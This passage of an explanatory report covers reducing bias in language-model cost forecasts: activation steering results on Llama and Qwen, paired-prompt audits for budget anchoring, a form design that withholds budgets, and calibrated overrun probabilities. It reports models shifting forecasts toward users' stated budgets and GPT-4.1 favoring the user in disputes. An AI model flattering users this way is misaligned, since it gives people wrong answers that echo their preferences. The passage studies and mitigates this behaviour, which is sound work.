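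Steering changes a model's activations while it answers. *CogBias* found a direction in those activations that separates prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it, then subtracted that direction. This reduced biased responses by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama lost less than one point on 25 tests of general ability, but Qwen lost 19 points when steered against judgment biases. Random directions worked almost as well, which suggests that much of the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than removing a specific bias. Suppressing ten attention heads in the bargaining experiment did much less harm but reduced anchoring only slightly. Neither method is available to users of ordinary chat services.

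### Building safeguards into a service

A company that offers cost forecasts can use a paired-prompt audit to measure how much a user's budget or quoted estimate shifts its model's forecast. It would send the model the same description of a kitchen renovation several times, changing only the user's number. *Position* notes that sycophancy researchers already keep the task fixed and vary only the user's stated preference. Using this method as a routine check on renovation forecasts is still a proposal.

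Such an audit should include requests with no number, budgets based on savings that fall above and below the baseline, and quotes of stated accuracy. A good model would show a pull of 0 from the budgets and give the quotes their proper weight, so the audit would catch both a model that is too easily influenced and one that ignores good evidence. It doesn't require final bills. Suppose repeated forecasts for the same kitchen have a standard deviation of $3,000 and the budget is $12,000 below the baseline. About 100 pairs of requests would give an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 0.1, if the pull is similar for every kitchen.

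The company should look at individual shifts as well as the average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while each person still gets a wrong answer. In the dispute experiment, GPT-4.1 favored the user overall but favored the other person in a minority of disputes. The company would also need to repeat the audit whenever it changes models, because a prompt that improves one model's answers can make another's worse.

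A service could also keep budgets out of the forecast by using a form with separate fields for the job description, the spending limit, and any quotes with their sources. The program would send the model only the description for the first forecast, then use the quotes to update the forecast and the limit to plan possible cuts. The experiments on removing information support this design, but nobody appears to have tested such a form for renovations. Some people would still type their budget into the description, so the program would have to find and remove it. The form would also need to ask directly about cabinets and appliances, since a budget sometimes stands in for those details. If it is unclear what a number represents, the service can ask the user, which worked well in the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues.

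The forecast can then be shown beside the budget, with the chance that the job will exceed it. For a household with $40,000, that chance is 9% under the $32,000 baseline forecast and 21% after the builder's $45,000 quote. These percentages are reliable only if the model is well calibrated. If its baseline range were half as wide as it should be, the stated chance of exceeding $40,000 would be less than 1%. A company with enough past bills can correct the ranges with conformal prediction before showing these figures. No one seems to have tested whether showing them helps households plan better. If the ranges are accurate, a household that has seen the quote and wants at most a 5% chance of running short would need to set aside about $44,200 or choose a smaller job.
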